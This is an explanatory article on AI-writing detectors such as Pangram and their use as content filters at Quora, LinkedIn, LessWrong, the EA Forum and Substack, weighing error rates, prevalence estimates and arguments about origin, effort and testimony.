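# AI-writing detectors as filters for low-effort content

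## What AI-text detectors are and how they came to be used as filters

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, wrote a given passage. Early interest came largely from teachers worried about homework. By 2026, forums, publishers, conferences and ordinary readers were also using detectors to decide what deserves attention.

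Detectors came to be used as filters because language models made text much faster to write but no faster to read or judge. An essay, a product review or a considered answer to a stranger's question used to take its author an hour or an afternoon. That effort limited the supply and gave readers a rough signal that somebody had thought the piece worth writing. A language model produces the same number of words in seconds. Max Spero, chief executive of Pangram, the New York company that sells the best-known detector, calls AI content "a tax on readers' time" in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. A site that receives more text than anyone can read has to sort it before reading it, and a detector can do that with little effort.

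### What the terms mean

For a whole document, a detector returns an AI score, usually the share of passages it classes as machine-written. A score of 40% then means that the program attributes about two fifths of the text to a machine, not that there is a 40% chance that a machine wrote all of it. Pangram's program sorts passages into three classes: human, AI-generated and, between the two, AI-assisted, which means that a person and a model both shaped the wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI detector Pangram raises $50M from a16z, months after a $9M round*).

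Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a platform acts on a text. Any threshold can produce false positives, which are human-written texts classed as machine-written, and false negatives, which are machine-written texts classed as human. The false positive rate is the share of all human-written texts that the detector misclassifies, and the false negative rate is the share of all machine-written texts that it misclassifies. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human authors but lets more machine text through, so a site has to decide which mistake is worse. According to Stanciuc, Spero told Bloomberg that Pangram treats a false positive as ten times worse than a false negative.

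Even a detector that never made either mistake would show only whether a person or a model worded the text, not how much work went into it or whether it is worth reading. The three often go together, which is why people confuse them, but they don't have to. A biologist may spend a year on an experiment, check every figure, and then have a model write up the result because English is her third language. A consultant may quickly type three paragraphs of clichés by hand. An automated weather report takes little effort to produce but is useful to anyone who wants to know whether it will rain.

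An origin filter removes, demotes or labels text because a detector classes it as machine-written. A quality filter sorts text by how useful it is to readers. Most of the dispute over detectors is about how well an origin filter can serve as a quality filter.

What most readers want less of is low-effort content: text whose author spent little thought or checking on it, whatever tool produced the words. "Slop", the popular word for generic, low-value content that appears to come from an AI, is narrower in one way (the consultant's clichés don't count) and vaguer in every other. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, think it will never have a sharp boundary, and they offer instead some features that typical cases share:

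- Superficial competence: the piece has a polish that would take a person real skill, with little substance, craft or intent to communicate underneath.
- Asymmetric effort: making it took far less work than the same thing would have taken without AI. Some effort is still possible, since a person may try many prompts to get the effect they want.
- Mass producibility: it belongs to a system of production and distribution that can turn out such pieces for a mass audience.

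Detectors analyse wording, and none of these features is itself a matter of wording. A detector can pick up asymmetric effort only indirectly, on the assumption that anyone who used a model for the writing also used it for the thinking. Kommers and colleagues also dispute that slop is worthless. Much niche content has too small an audience to justify a person's labour, and they argue that slop spreads partly because it meets demand for such content.

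### From OpenAI's classifier to Pangram

The detectors of 2023 performed poorly. OpenAI released one in January, two months after it released ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that, on a deliberately hard set of English texts, the program caught 26% of the machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, it would flag 35 texts in a batch of 100 machine-written and 100 human ones, and nine of the 35 would be by people. OpenAI warned that the program was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, which is longer than most comments and forum replies, and that nobody should use it as the main basis for a decision. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing the low accuracy. A much-cited test of 14 detectors that year found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator, a publication about digital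 deception.

Commercial detectors then got much better. Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram in 2023. *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* profile of Spero, cites a 2025 University of Chicago study that found error rates of "essentially zero" on medium-length and long passages. Pangram puts its own false positive rate at about one in 10,000. Indicator accepts that detectors have improved but complains that people treat a probabilistic verdict as infallible, when it should be one element of a broader investigation.

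Use of Pangram's detector grew quickly anyway. TBPN Digest's *Pangram Labs' AI slop detector goes viral* (2026), a summary of an interview with Spero, reports that users and queries rose 25-fold between July 2025 and January 2026, largely because of a bot that publicly flagged AI-written posts on Twitter. Readers also began running published work through the detector themselves. Ruberry's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) links the detector to the collapse of a lucrative book deal and the exposure of AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. In December 2026 Pangram raised $50 million at a reported valuation of $250 million, about five times its July valuation.

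### How much machine-written text there is

Because of Pangram's success, most estimates of how much text AI now writes rely on its detector, and some come from the company itself.

In the largest study of newspapers, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram over 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The detector classed 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, meaning that it classed some passages as human and others as machine-written. Spero and Emi are among the study's authors. As a check, the team ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram had classed as human but on only 78.4% of those Pangram had classed as AI-generated. The team attributes this gap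 to the two programs' different handling of mixed text.

The share varied widely around this average. It was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Among articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, it was 31%. In The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, 4.5% of opinion pieces contained detected AI text, compared with 0.7% of news articles. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) covers one month of guest columns in the same three newspapers a year later. Pangram labelled 10 of those 310 columns as at least 80% AI.

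Social feeds contain far more. The figures here are Pangram's own. From April to June 2026 the company collected 1,002,627 posts that had passed through the browsers of people who use its extension and had agreed to share data, counting each post once and leaving out anything under 50 words, as PPC Land describes. The Decoder gives the share that the detector classed as fully AI-generated:

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words |
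|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X (Twitter) | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These users are not a random sample. Spero told 404 Media that the numbers are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are also more likely to mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the numbers could also be too high, because people whose feeds are full of AI text have the most reason to install a detector.

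Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written depend heavily on what one counts. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, ran an open version of Pangram's detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10%. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate about 24% of all pages for August 2026, using a sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages that goes back to 2019. They estimate how often a detector errs on each kind of page and correct the total for false positives and false negatives. This correction and the choice of pages are the likely reasons their figure is so much higher than Pew's. Their wider range of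 languages cannot explain the difference, because they find more AI text on English pages than on others.

Visokay and colleagues also find that the growth is speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since, and that most of it comes from small sites that few others link to. By contrast, Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that the share of newly published online articles written mainly by AI has stayed near 50% for more than a year.

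### What a platform can do with a score

A platform can reject, demote, or label a text that a detector gives a high score, or it can leave readers to run the scan themselves. Quora, the question-and-answer site, rejects high-scoring texts.

In 2026 LinkedIn began keeping generic AI posts out of its recommendations without removing them, so a flagged post mostly stays within its author's own network, according to The Decoder. The company built its own detection system, which targets a mixture of origin and quality, including both phrasing typical of chatbots and recycled "thought leadership", according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. LinkedIn claims 94% accuracy in early tests but has published nothing on false positives, The Next Web notes. It also gave users a "seems like AI slop" button, which more than a million people clicked in two weeks. Rogelberg (2026),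 in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports the company's statement that views of what it classes as slop have fallen by 40%. That figure shows that demotion reduces views, but not whether the demoted posts were slop, since LinkedIn's own classification defines the category.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, runs Pangram on drafts, labels posts with more than a small amount of AI writing, and lets authors dispute the label. The newsletter platform Substack has let readers check any post or comment with Pangram since July 2026.

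How much a false positive harms an author depends on which of these arrangements is used. Rejection cuts off every reader, while a label drives away only the readers who mind it, and a scan on request affects only those who ask for one. The harm from demotion is harder to judge, because an author whose post does badly may never find out why.

### Quora's screening

Quora depends on unpaid users to answer questions, and AI-generated spam reached it early. Spammers could post hundreds or thousands of plausible answers with little effort. Android Authority's *PSA* (2024) describes fake profiles that used AI to write popular answers on medical topics, reached the top of Google's results through Quora, and used those answers to sell affiliate products. Originality.ai, another detector company, estimated in *10.9% of Quora Answers are AI-Generated in 2024* that about one in nine answers that year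 was machine-written.

In April 2024 Quora began screening content with Pangram. The fullest account is Pangram's own, by Spero (2024), in *How Quora uses Pangram to handle AI-written answers*. Spero responds to the objection that an AI answer may be mediocre but is often roughly right, and so is better than no answer, by pointing to its effects on other people. Once a question has a passable answer, a person with first-hand experience is less likely to write a better one. Attention is limited, so each AI answer in a feed displaces one by a person. Visitors who notice that a chatbot wrote the answers may as well go to the chatbot.

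These effects don't depend on the machine's answers being bad, and the first two would arguably get worse as the answers improved. Quora offers knowledge that its moderation lead, Lexie Wu, describes as "stuck in people's heads", so an answer there is worth reading largely because of who is speaking. The argument would be much weaker for an encyclopedia article or a bug report, where nobody cares whose experience lies behind the text. Even on Quora, the rule also catches people who have the experience and let a model phrase it, though these reasons hardly apply to them.

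Spero reports that Quora had identified more than a million AI-generated posts by September 2024. He does not give the threshold or the number of human answers wrongly flagged. If Pangram's false-positive rate of one in 10,000 held on Quora, the detector would wrongly flag about a hundred of every million human answers. But TBPN Digest's interview summary gives 75 words as the minimum for reliable detection, and a useful answer can be shorter than that. The same summary reports that by January 2026 Quora was sending most submissions through the detector to enforce a policy of no AI content. According to Pangram's *AI detection for trust & safety*, such customers typically scan text before publication or pass flagged items to human moderators, but neither Spero nor the interview summary specifies which Quora does.

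Quora made an exception for its own chatbot service, Poe. In May 2024, a month after the screening began, the site was showing Poe's answers on some questions, according to a TechCrunch report that Nieman Lab (2024) excerpted. Quora judged those answers by asking users in a survey whether they found them useful.

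## The case for filtering out machine-written text

Quora's reasons for keeping out machine-written answers would hold even if the answers were good. Many people who want to filter text by origin also treat machine wording as a sign that the author did little work. Most of them accept that a model can phrase a careful person's ideas, but they argue that when a stranger's text reads like a chatbot's, there is usually little thought behind it, and that checking would take the reader the time a filter would have saved.

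### Effort as evidence of thought

In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, Martsinovich calls the signal that a writer's effort used to give readers "proof-of-thought", and thinks readers can no longer rely on it.

The argument comes from the economics of signalling. Gans's *Do we like to read what AI writes?* compares writing with advertising as the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained it. Buyers can infer something from an expensive campaign, whatever its content, because only a seller who expected good sales would pay for one. Writing worked in a similar way, because people with nothing to say could fill three pages but rarely found it worth the effort. With a language model, people can produce the same three pages with little effort, whether or not they have something to say.

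How much AI weakens writing as evidence depends on whom it helps. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* studied people who evaluate pitches in hiring and entrepreneurship. When candidates could use AI to write their pitches, evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks and market research, rose by about 6% to 9%. The AI improved weak candidates' pitches slightly more than strong candidates' pitches, which made the two groups harder to tell apart, though the difference was statistically weak. Had it helped strong candidates more, pitches would have become a better guide to quality. The rise in demand suggests that pitches lost some of their value as evidence but kept most of it.

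A second argument is that people do much of their thinking while they write. Alpert (2026) points out that teams write technical specifications and incident reports partly to make somebody think the problem through, so an author who generates the document skips its main purpose. In *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, an EA Forum member tests this on a subject they know well. Asked for a paragraph on the smuggling of AI chips, Anthropic's chatbot Claude listed the chips' compactness among the things that make them easy to smuggle. The member objects that smugglers usually move whole servers, which are not compact, and that they relabel the goods and ship them openly, so size hardly matters. The paragraph contained several similar faults that most readers would have missed. The member argues that a person drafting it would have had to notice the gaps in their own knowledge.

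Oxide, a computer company that has published its rules on using language models, describes a social contract in which the writer has worked harder than the reader. Readers rely on this when a text is difficult. A reader who gets stuck has reason to keep trying because they can assume the writer understood the point, but if a model wrote the passage, there may be nothing to understand.

Oxide bars language models from writing its blog posts, emails and chat messages, but allows them for what it calls operational writing, such as system documentation, where readers want correct information and don't care who wrote it. That seems like the right boundary, because the effort behind a text matters most to readers who have to trust the writer's thinking.

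### Who spends the time

Brooks (2026) describes a tutor who sends parents weekly progress updates. One parent replied with a 3,000-word email that had section headings and the son's name in bold throughout. The email probably took seconds to generate, but the tutor would need twelve minutes to read it at an ordinary 250 words a minute. Brooks considers this bad manners because one person works harder so that another can work, think or care less.

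The imbalance between writing time and reading time grows with the audience. Two hundred people who each spend twelve minutes on a post spend forty hours in total. Alpert argues that authors should spend more time on a document than its readers do, and that sending out a long expansion of a short prompt is disrespectful because the readers could have asked ChatGPT themselves. In *The revolt of the reader*, Cantrill (2026) asks authors who do this to publish the prompt instead.

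Asking to read the prompt instead is reasonable when the author typed two lines, but not when the author dictated for half an hour and had a model organize the result. In that case, the prompt is longer and harder to read than the finished text. The argument that machine-written text wastes readers' time applies to text that is longer than what its author put in, and a detector does not measure that.

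Cantrill, who works at Oxide and extended its rules to require that Pangram classify its public writing as human, also argues that readers have begun filtering for themselves. He cites Cynthia Dunlop's survey of 668 developers, in which 78% said they stop reading immediately when they notice a language model's writing, and 71% said they avoid the author afterwards. The respondents probably feel more strongly about the subject than most people, as Cantrill partly concedes, and their habits were self-reported. He thinks these respondents matter anyway, because active readers are the ones who recommend things to others.

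Cantrill expects reliable detectors to affect machine-written prose the way filters affected email spam. In the early 2000s, people feared that spam would destroy email. Later in the decade, filters became good enough to make spamming unprofitable, and legitimate businesses grew careful about bulk mail because a spam label could ruin them. The economic comparison holds, but nearly everyone agrees that spam is unwanted, while people disagree about whether readers want a given piece of machine-written text.

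### Checking costs as much as reading

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the economist Alex Imas's answer to the argument that readers should simply keep good machine-written text and drop the bad. Imas was discussing peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Pangram's detector classed 15,899 reviews at ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, as fully AI-generated.

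Imas argues that reviewers have a strong temptation to use a model, which can produce a review in minutes. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *The actual AI problem in academic economics* (2026), a review used to take half a day to a day and a half, with almost no direct reward for doing it well. The conference then receives careful and careless reviews that look alike, which economists call a pooling equilibrium. An organiser can only find out whether a machine-written review is right by reviewing the paper, which is the work the review was supposed to save. Because generated reviews are so much easier to produce, Imas expects them to crowd out human judgement within a few rounds of reviewing.

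If the model reviews better than people do, though, the conference should run it directly and drop the reviewers. Either way, nobody gains from a person passing off a model's review as their own.

This seems to me the best of the arguments for a filter, because it works even if some machine-written reviews are excellent.

The argument is also narrower than it looks. Imas objects to reviewers who hand over their judgement to a model, which doesn't include those who read the paper, reach a verdict and have a model phrase it. The crowding out of careful reviewers is still a forecast, because Emi's count shows that many reviewers already submit generated reviews but doesn't show that careful ones are giving up.

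The same problem appears wherever there is more text than people can judge, and on a forum it hurts newcomers first. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader describes seeing 15 to 20 new posts a day, mostly from new accounts and with a single upvote. The reader wants to give real newcomers a chance, but finds that most of the long, complicated posts are fully AI-generated.

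Suppose 15 new posts appear, ten of them generated with no thought behind them, and a reader has time for five. If she can't tell from the titles which are which, she will on average open fewer than two posts written by people. With a reliable label, she can read all five that people wrote. The label helps her as long as most of the ten generated posts are empty, but if several are worth reading, she will miss them by filtering them out.

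### Recognisable text as unrevised text

The last argument is that text a detector flags has probably not been carefully edited. Models have a recognisable default style, and an author who cuts filler from a draft and replaces vague phrases with what they actually know removes much of that style.

Andrew Wheeler takes clearly AI-written text as a sign of little care or effort, though he uses language models for some of his own writing. He gives the model his earlier work and a detailed outline, then goes through several rounds of changes, and he reports that Pangram does not class the result as obviously AI. Cantrill suspects that people who leave in the telltale phrases have not read their own text. The forum for VCV Rack, a music program, has a rule based on the same idea, titled *Unreviewed AI posts are banned*. It allows AI drafting, but moderators may remove anything that looks like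 unreviewed output.

If the argument is right, some of a detector's misses do no harm. When a machine-drafted text passes because its author rewrote it, a quality filter should let it through too.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Wheeler tested his own writing, and he starts by showing the model his earlier work, so the result may owe more to the model imitating his style than to the revision. Revising is also different from checking, since an author can verify every claim in a draft without rewording it, or reword it and leave the errors in. Oxide notes that a flagged passage in its staff's writing may come from someone innocently accepting a model's suggested edit.

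### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, first tried to regulate effort directly. Its 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using AI text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, vouched for everything, and left out whatever they had not verified or did not understand. A rough guideline asked them to spend at least one minute per 50 words. This quantified the idea that writers should work harder than readers, since a 1,500-word post would take at least half an hour to write, about five times as long as it takes to read.

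Moderators could not see how long an author had spent writing, so in practice the policy regulated wording instead of effort. It also told authors to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The moderators said this clause made the policy a de facto ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

In March 2026 LessWrong replaced its policy on LLM output. The term now covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. All of it must go into marked blocks that name the model. Light editing by a model is exempt, as are code and human prose that uses facts or arguments found with a model's help. The site scans the text outside the blocks and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. This now applies to established users as well as newcomers.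 The moderators lowered the threshold after watching submissions for some months, but did not publish the number.

The moderators' main reason for filtering out machine-written text is that a post should be its author's testimony, a view with its own literature. They also worry that a model asked to polish a draft will swap words and insert qualifications that change what the author claimed. The author often doesn't notice because the prose is smooth, and if asked later why they are so confident of a claim, they may find that they are not. One dissenting moderator cares more that a person who posts a statement implicitly vouches that it is interesting enough to deserve a place in the conversation.

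Users objected mainly to where the policy drew the line. Neel Nanda, a prominent AI safety researcher, dictates drafts, has a model write them up in the style of past posts, and then edits the result. Read literally, the policy would have put several of Nanda's most popular posts inside a block that Nanda expected readers to see as a sign of slop. The moderators replied that transcription with light editing was fine, and that the posts would have passed the detector anyway. Nanda proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written every word. A moderator answered that people, including many established users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of them, but offered to exempt authors who asked before publishing.

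If authors could reliably report how much of a text was theirs, nobody would need a detector to find out. But the exemption shows that the moderators don't treat the score as conclusive when they know the writer.

Newcomers have less standing to ask that their posts be judged on quality rather than origin. In *A letter to the Editor*, Richard, a new LessWrong member whose dashes and formal style tend to set off detectors, accepts that blatantly generated posts should be rejected but asks for "quality control, not a purity test". One commenter replied that LessWrong's policy is in practice more about quality than origin.

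### The EA Forum's labels

The EA Forum began with an honour system. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind, but they also rejected unrestricted use. From 7 May 2026, authors who had used a model to write substantial parts of a post had to disclose it at the top. Tremlett acknowledged that the rule was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly more burdensome.

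The disclosure policy lasted eight weeks. Conscientious authors who had used a model only for research, or not at all, added notices that readers then had to skip. Careless authors disclosed too little, and some published low-effort generated posts that opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. The notices therefore burdened the wrong people, and readers could learn little from them about how much work had gone into a post.

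Meanwhile the moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide whether a post needed a notice, and found it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July they dropped the requirement and brought in the automatic labels. A post is now labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or gets no label. They chose broad bands so that the labels would not depend on exact scores. Comments and short posts get no labels.

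Separately from the labels, the moderators move low-quality and off-topic posts off the front page, and they wrote in July that fully AI-written text was "overwhelmingly likely" to be one or the other. When a commenter on the EA Forum asked why people assume AI-written posts are bad, the reply was that this view came from reading a lot of them.

The moderators' impression deserves weight because they see far more submissions than ordinary readers do, including ones nobody else gets to read. But they gave no count, and a moderator who can see a post's score before judging it is not a neutral judge of its quality. Their claim also rests partly on posts being "off topic", which a post can be however much effort went into it. And it covers only fully AI-written posts on one forum in mid-2026, not the larger and more varied group of posts that a person and a model wrote together.

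### Why not leave it to votes?

Both forums already filter posts by quality through votes. Readers vote posts up or down, and the total, called karma, helps decide how many people see a post. Vasco Grilo, an EA Forum user who does not publish AI text, argued that this was enough, because readers can skim an empty post and move on, and a post with few votes will be seen by fewer people.

Tremlett and Francis argued that skimming doesn't filter out these posts because they look like good ones. Only a close reading shows that they contain no ideas, or a couple of bullet points' worth padded out with repetition. Voting can also fail to filter them out. In the 2025 discussion of the rules on LessWrong, a commenter pointed to a vapid and obviously machine-written post that got more than 70 upvotes on Hacker News, a news site for programmers.

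The same disagreement resurfaced on the EA Forum after the labels were introduced. In response to the complaint that long generated posts take too much time to assess, one member argued that a post which is hard to assess will get little karma and so waste few people's time. That is true for most readers, but a post gets votes only after somebody has read it. A new post by an unknown person has none, whether it took a month or a minute to write, so the burden falls on the few volunteers who read new posts first. If they give up, good newcomers never get the votes that would have set them apart. A detector can sort posts before anyone has read them, but it sorts them by origin, so it saves the volunteers' time only to the extent that origin predicts quality.

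The daily reader who complained wanted the Forum to delete the flagged posts, or at least to show the label in the list of new posts. The head of the team that runs the site was not sure that any clear rule against AI-written posts would work, and cited a post on animal welfare technology. Its two authors had spoken their detailed thoughts to a language model, which turned them into a post they might otherwise never have written. The team still moves poor posts off the front page case by case.

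## The case for telling readers who wrote the text

Most people who want to filter out machine-written text expect it to be poor. Others would object to undisclosed machine writing even if it were excellent, because they think readers should know whose words they are reading, and they want detectors as a check on honesty. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, accepts that a masterpiece by a robot would still be a masterpiece, but regards passing it off as one's own work as a form of fraud.

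### Text as testimony

The fullest argument for this view is TsviBT's (2025) LessWrong post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. It begins with two people who think in different ways but happen to publish identical texts. TsviBT argues that the thinking behind a text matters even though readers see only the text, because how they should interpret it and respond to it depends on what produced it.

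Suppose a diner and a model each write a restaurant review containing the sentence "The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us twice." Only the diner's sentence is evidence about the restaurant.

TsviBT thinks the same holds for most public writing. Much of what people tell each other, including expert opinions and personal stories, is hard to check, so readers must often rely on trust. They can do so because a person who asserts something also implies that they believe it, have good reason to, and will explain it if asked. Readers then keep track of who turns out to be right, learning to trust one acquaintance about mathematics and another about handling people, and to discount someone who has been confidently wrong. TsviBT argues that an author who makes a mistake can't avoid this loss of trust by explaining afterwards that a chatbot wrote the passage.

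Readers also need to know where a claim started. In TsviBT's example, Carol says that Alice is a liar, Bob says that Alice is a cheat, and David concludes that people should shun Alice. If Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, David has only one witness, and he can find that out by asking them. A model's summary blends many sources into what looks like a consensus, and the reader has nobody to ask. Citations would solve much of this, though, and plenty of human writing lacks them too.

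TsviBT argues against publishing a model's text even when the author says they have checked it. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, they don't know it well enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that anyone who has investigated a subject could write something better is weak, since a person can know a subject thoroughly and write badly, especially in a second language. TsviBT would still prefer the bad version, because a person struggling to express a real idea leaves clues to what they meant, which a model's version removes. That preference makes sense for a reader who has time to work out the clues.

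TsviBT concedes that the objection gets weaker the more an author changes the model's draft, and expects anyone who thinks hard about such a draft to change a lot, because the drafts are bad. That judgement was about 2025 models. With a better model, a user could think just as hard, checking the draft line by line, and find nothing to correct.

TsviBT thinks that a model's text is not the testimony of the person who posts it, even if models turn out to have minds.

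### Vouching for what is worth saying

The dissenting LessWrong moderator cares less about whether authors believe what they post than about their implied promise that each statement is worth saying.

People can vouch for words they didn't write. The editor of an anthology vouches for every essay in it. A forum member who quotes a chatbot's answer because one step in it is clever vouches for the answer without claiming to believe all of it. Readers can't rely on this when an author with two points asks a model for an article and posts the twelve paragraphs it returns, because nobody decided that the other ten paragraphs were worth reading. The moderator would therefore like LessWrong to display model text more like a quotation, so that people skimming don't mistake it for the author's own prose.

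A detector is a poor way to check whether an author vouches for a text. An author who deletes ten weak paragraphs and keeps two good ones has chosen what is worth saying, but the AI score may still be 100% if a model worded those two.

### Machine writing as fraud

Whitcomb's charge of fraud is simpler, because it requires only that the author misled the reader, however good the text is. An essay in the literary magazine EPOCH describes weeping at an AI-generated nostalgia video in 2025, but still condemns making art this way as contempt for its audience.

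Disclosure fully answers the fraud argument, that AI text wrongs readers by misleading them, because a poem published under the model's name deceives nobody. It answers the testimony argument only by warning readers that the poem won't tell them what a person thinks or feels.

Whether undisclosed AI use misleads readers depends on what they expect. Few people imagine that a particular person chose every word of a company's terms of service, but subscribers to a personal newsletter usually expect the named author to have written it, and some pay for that. If most newsletter writers used models and everyone knew it, an author who said nothing would mislead fewer people.

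### Substack's scan feature

Substack put this position into practice in July 2026. The idea came partly from Jasmine Sun, a journalist and former Substack product manager, who kept telling people at the company to work with Pangram. According to CJR, Sun introduced Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, to Spero in June.

*Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026) announced the feature on 21 July. The title combines Claude with "catfishing", or deceiving someone online with a false identity. Best uses "Claudefishing" for a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, especially when they unknowingly give their attention to something "with no human thought on the other end". He quotes the essayist Freddie deBoer, who looks for other people in human-made art and calls being fooled about that "just a con". Two days earlier, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) described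 how a reader wrongly accused him of using AI, based on a Pangram result.

Readers can scan posts, comments, replies and notes (Substack's short public messages) that are longer than 100 words and were published on or after launch day. Pangram then estimates how much of the text the author wrote by hand and how much involved AI. Only the person who requested the scan sees the result. The feature started on the web and on iPhones, with Android to follow.

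Writers can run the same scan on a draft before publishing it, and they can add a "How I make this" statement explaining their process. One writer's statement, given in *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?*, describes the newsletter as "a NO-AI publication". A writer who thinks a scan is mistaken can report and remove it. Best doesn't mention any check on these reports, so a dishonest writer could presumably remove an accurate scan too.

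Writers can also turn detection off, and readers then see "AI detection unavailable". Miller (2026), in *This is the Line*, did this on principle and complains that Substack makes authors do it separately for every post. Readers may take the notice as an admission of AI use, but authors who object to detectors or fear a false positive have as much reason to turn the scan off as those hiding AI use.

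Best doesn't claim that the scan measures quality. He concedes that some work made with AI isn't slop and that people also produce slop without it. He adds that Pangram cannot detect how much care went into a text or whether its author used AI for research. His example is a reader who is happy with a sharp analysis that AI helped to present, but wants to spend time on replies only if a person wrote them. That reader needs to know where each text came from to apply these different standards.

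Substack has a commercial reason to help readers tell who wrote a text. Racket News, which publishes on the platform, notes that Substack's business was always a bet on the appeal of the human voice, so a flood of AI-generated text threatens its income. That motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why a company that says it welcomes AI tools would give readers a way to check for their use.

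### The writers' protest

Many writers objected immediately, some because they feared the scan would wrongly flag them. 404 Media reports in *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'* that Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, told her audience that a single false accusation could do almost irreversible damage to a writer's reputation.

Others objected even to accurate results. Mack Collier, who writes a small newsletter, refused to apologise for using AI and said it made his posts better. Monica Herbet, who uses AI but supplies the stories, opinions and final judgement herself, wrote that "the presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human" (quoted in McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*).

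Herbet is right, and Best had conceded much the same. But Herbet's point rebuts the view that AI text is worthless, while Best's complaint was that readers don't know what they are getting. Collier has already told his readers that he uses AI, so they would learn little from a scan.

Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter about using AI critically, asked what percentage of a piece is AI if he has the whole idea himself and then develops it in conversation with a model. He also worries that Substack's detection feature makes writers "guilty until proven human" (Weinreich, 2026, *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community*). He likes the "How I make this" statement because it lets writers explain themselves. But a statement depends on the writer's honesty, and the EA Forum dropped its disclosure rule after careless authors disclosed too little. Using both would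 give readers some check on the statement, along with an explanation of how the writer used AI that a percentage can't provide.

Some writers also supported the feature. Sam Kriss, a freelance writer with a popular newsletter, told Weinreich that platforms will survive only if they can guarantee that a person wrote what people are reading. Sarah Fay, who teaches creative writing at Northwestern University, sees nothing wrong with using AI but believes in transparency. She was surprised that so many people "would feel caught out".

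Substack replied that the tools were there to give readers context, not to penalise AI-assisted writing, and that scans do not affect which posts the platform helps people discover. Best told Weinreich that he expects new norms to develop, and that readers will be fine with heavily AI-assisted writing in some cases. The reply is fair about Substack's own conduct, but readers can penalise a writer by cancelling a subscription, and the feature gives them a reason to. Its supporters have to accept that consequence when the result is accurate, since they want readers to be able to act on the information.

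### Ghostwriting and dictation

Most people accept that politicians have speechwriters and that celebrities get help with their memoirs, so it might seem inconsistent to say that publishing a model's words as one's own is wrong.

Courts accept something similar. A lawyer often drafts a witness's written statement, which the witness then reads, corrects and swears to. The statement is still the witness's testimony, even though the lawyer wrote much of it, because the witness has confirmed it and the other side can ask questions about it. Lawfare, a legal publication, discusses a related idea in free-speech law, where protection for a model's words may depend on whether a person "adopted" them by knowingly presenting them as their own.

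By that standard, an author can adopt a chatbot's draft by checking it and being prepared to defend it. The testimony argument then applies only to text that nobody has adopted, and a detector can't show whether anyone has adopted a text.

A good ghostwriter interviews the client and asks about anything that doesn't make sense, whereas a chatbot will write the piece from one line of instructions. Ghostwriters also cost money, so few people hire one to write forty comments in an afternoon. But both differences concern how much thought is likely to have gone into the text, so they repeat the argument for filtering.

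For some writing, adoption isn't enough. TsviBT also wants to see how a person thinks, which shows in their choice of words and what they emphasise. Fay makes a similar point when she tells Weinreich that "editing is voice". Someone who reads a personal essay for this reason would be disappointed to learn that a hired writer wrote it, so to be consistent they should object to undisclosed ghostwriting as well as undisclosed AI use. A detector wouldn't help them, because it should class a ghostwriter's work as human, even though it should flag a chatbot's text written from the same notes.

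A person who dictates an essay to a transcription program supplies both the thoughts and the words, so nobody has reason to complain. If a model then rewrites the transcript into polished paragraphs, the beliefs are still the speaker's but much of the wording is not, and a detector may classify the whole text as machine-written.

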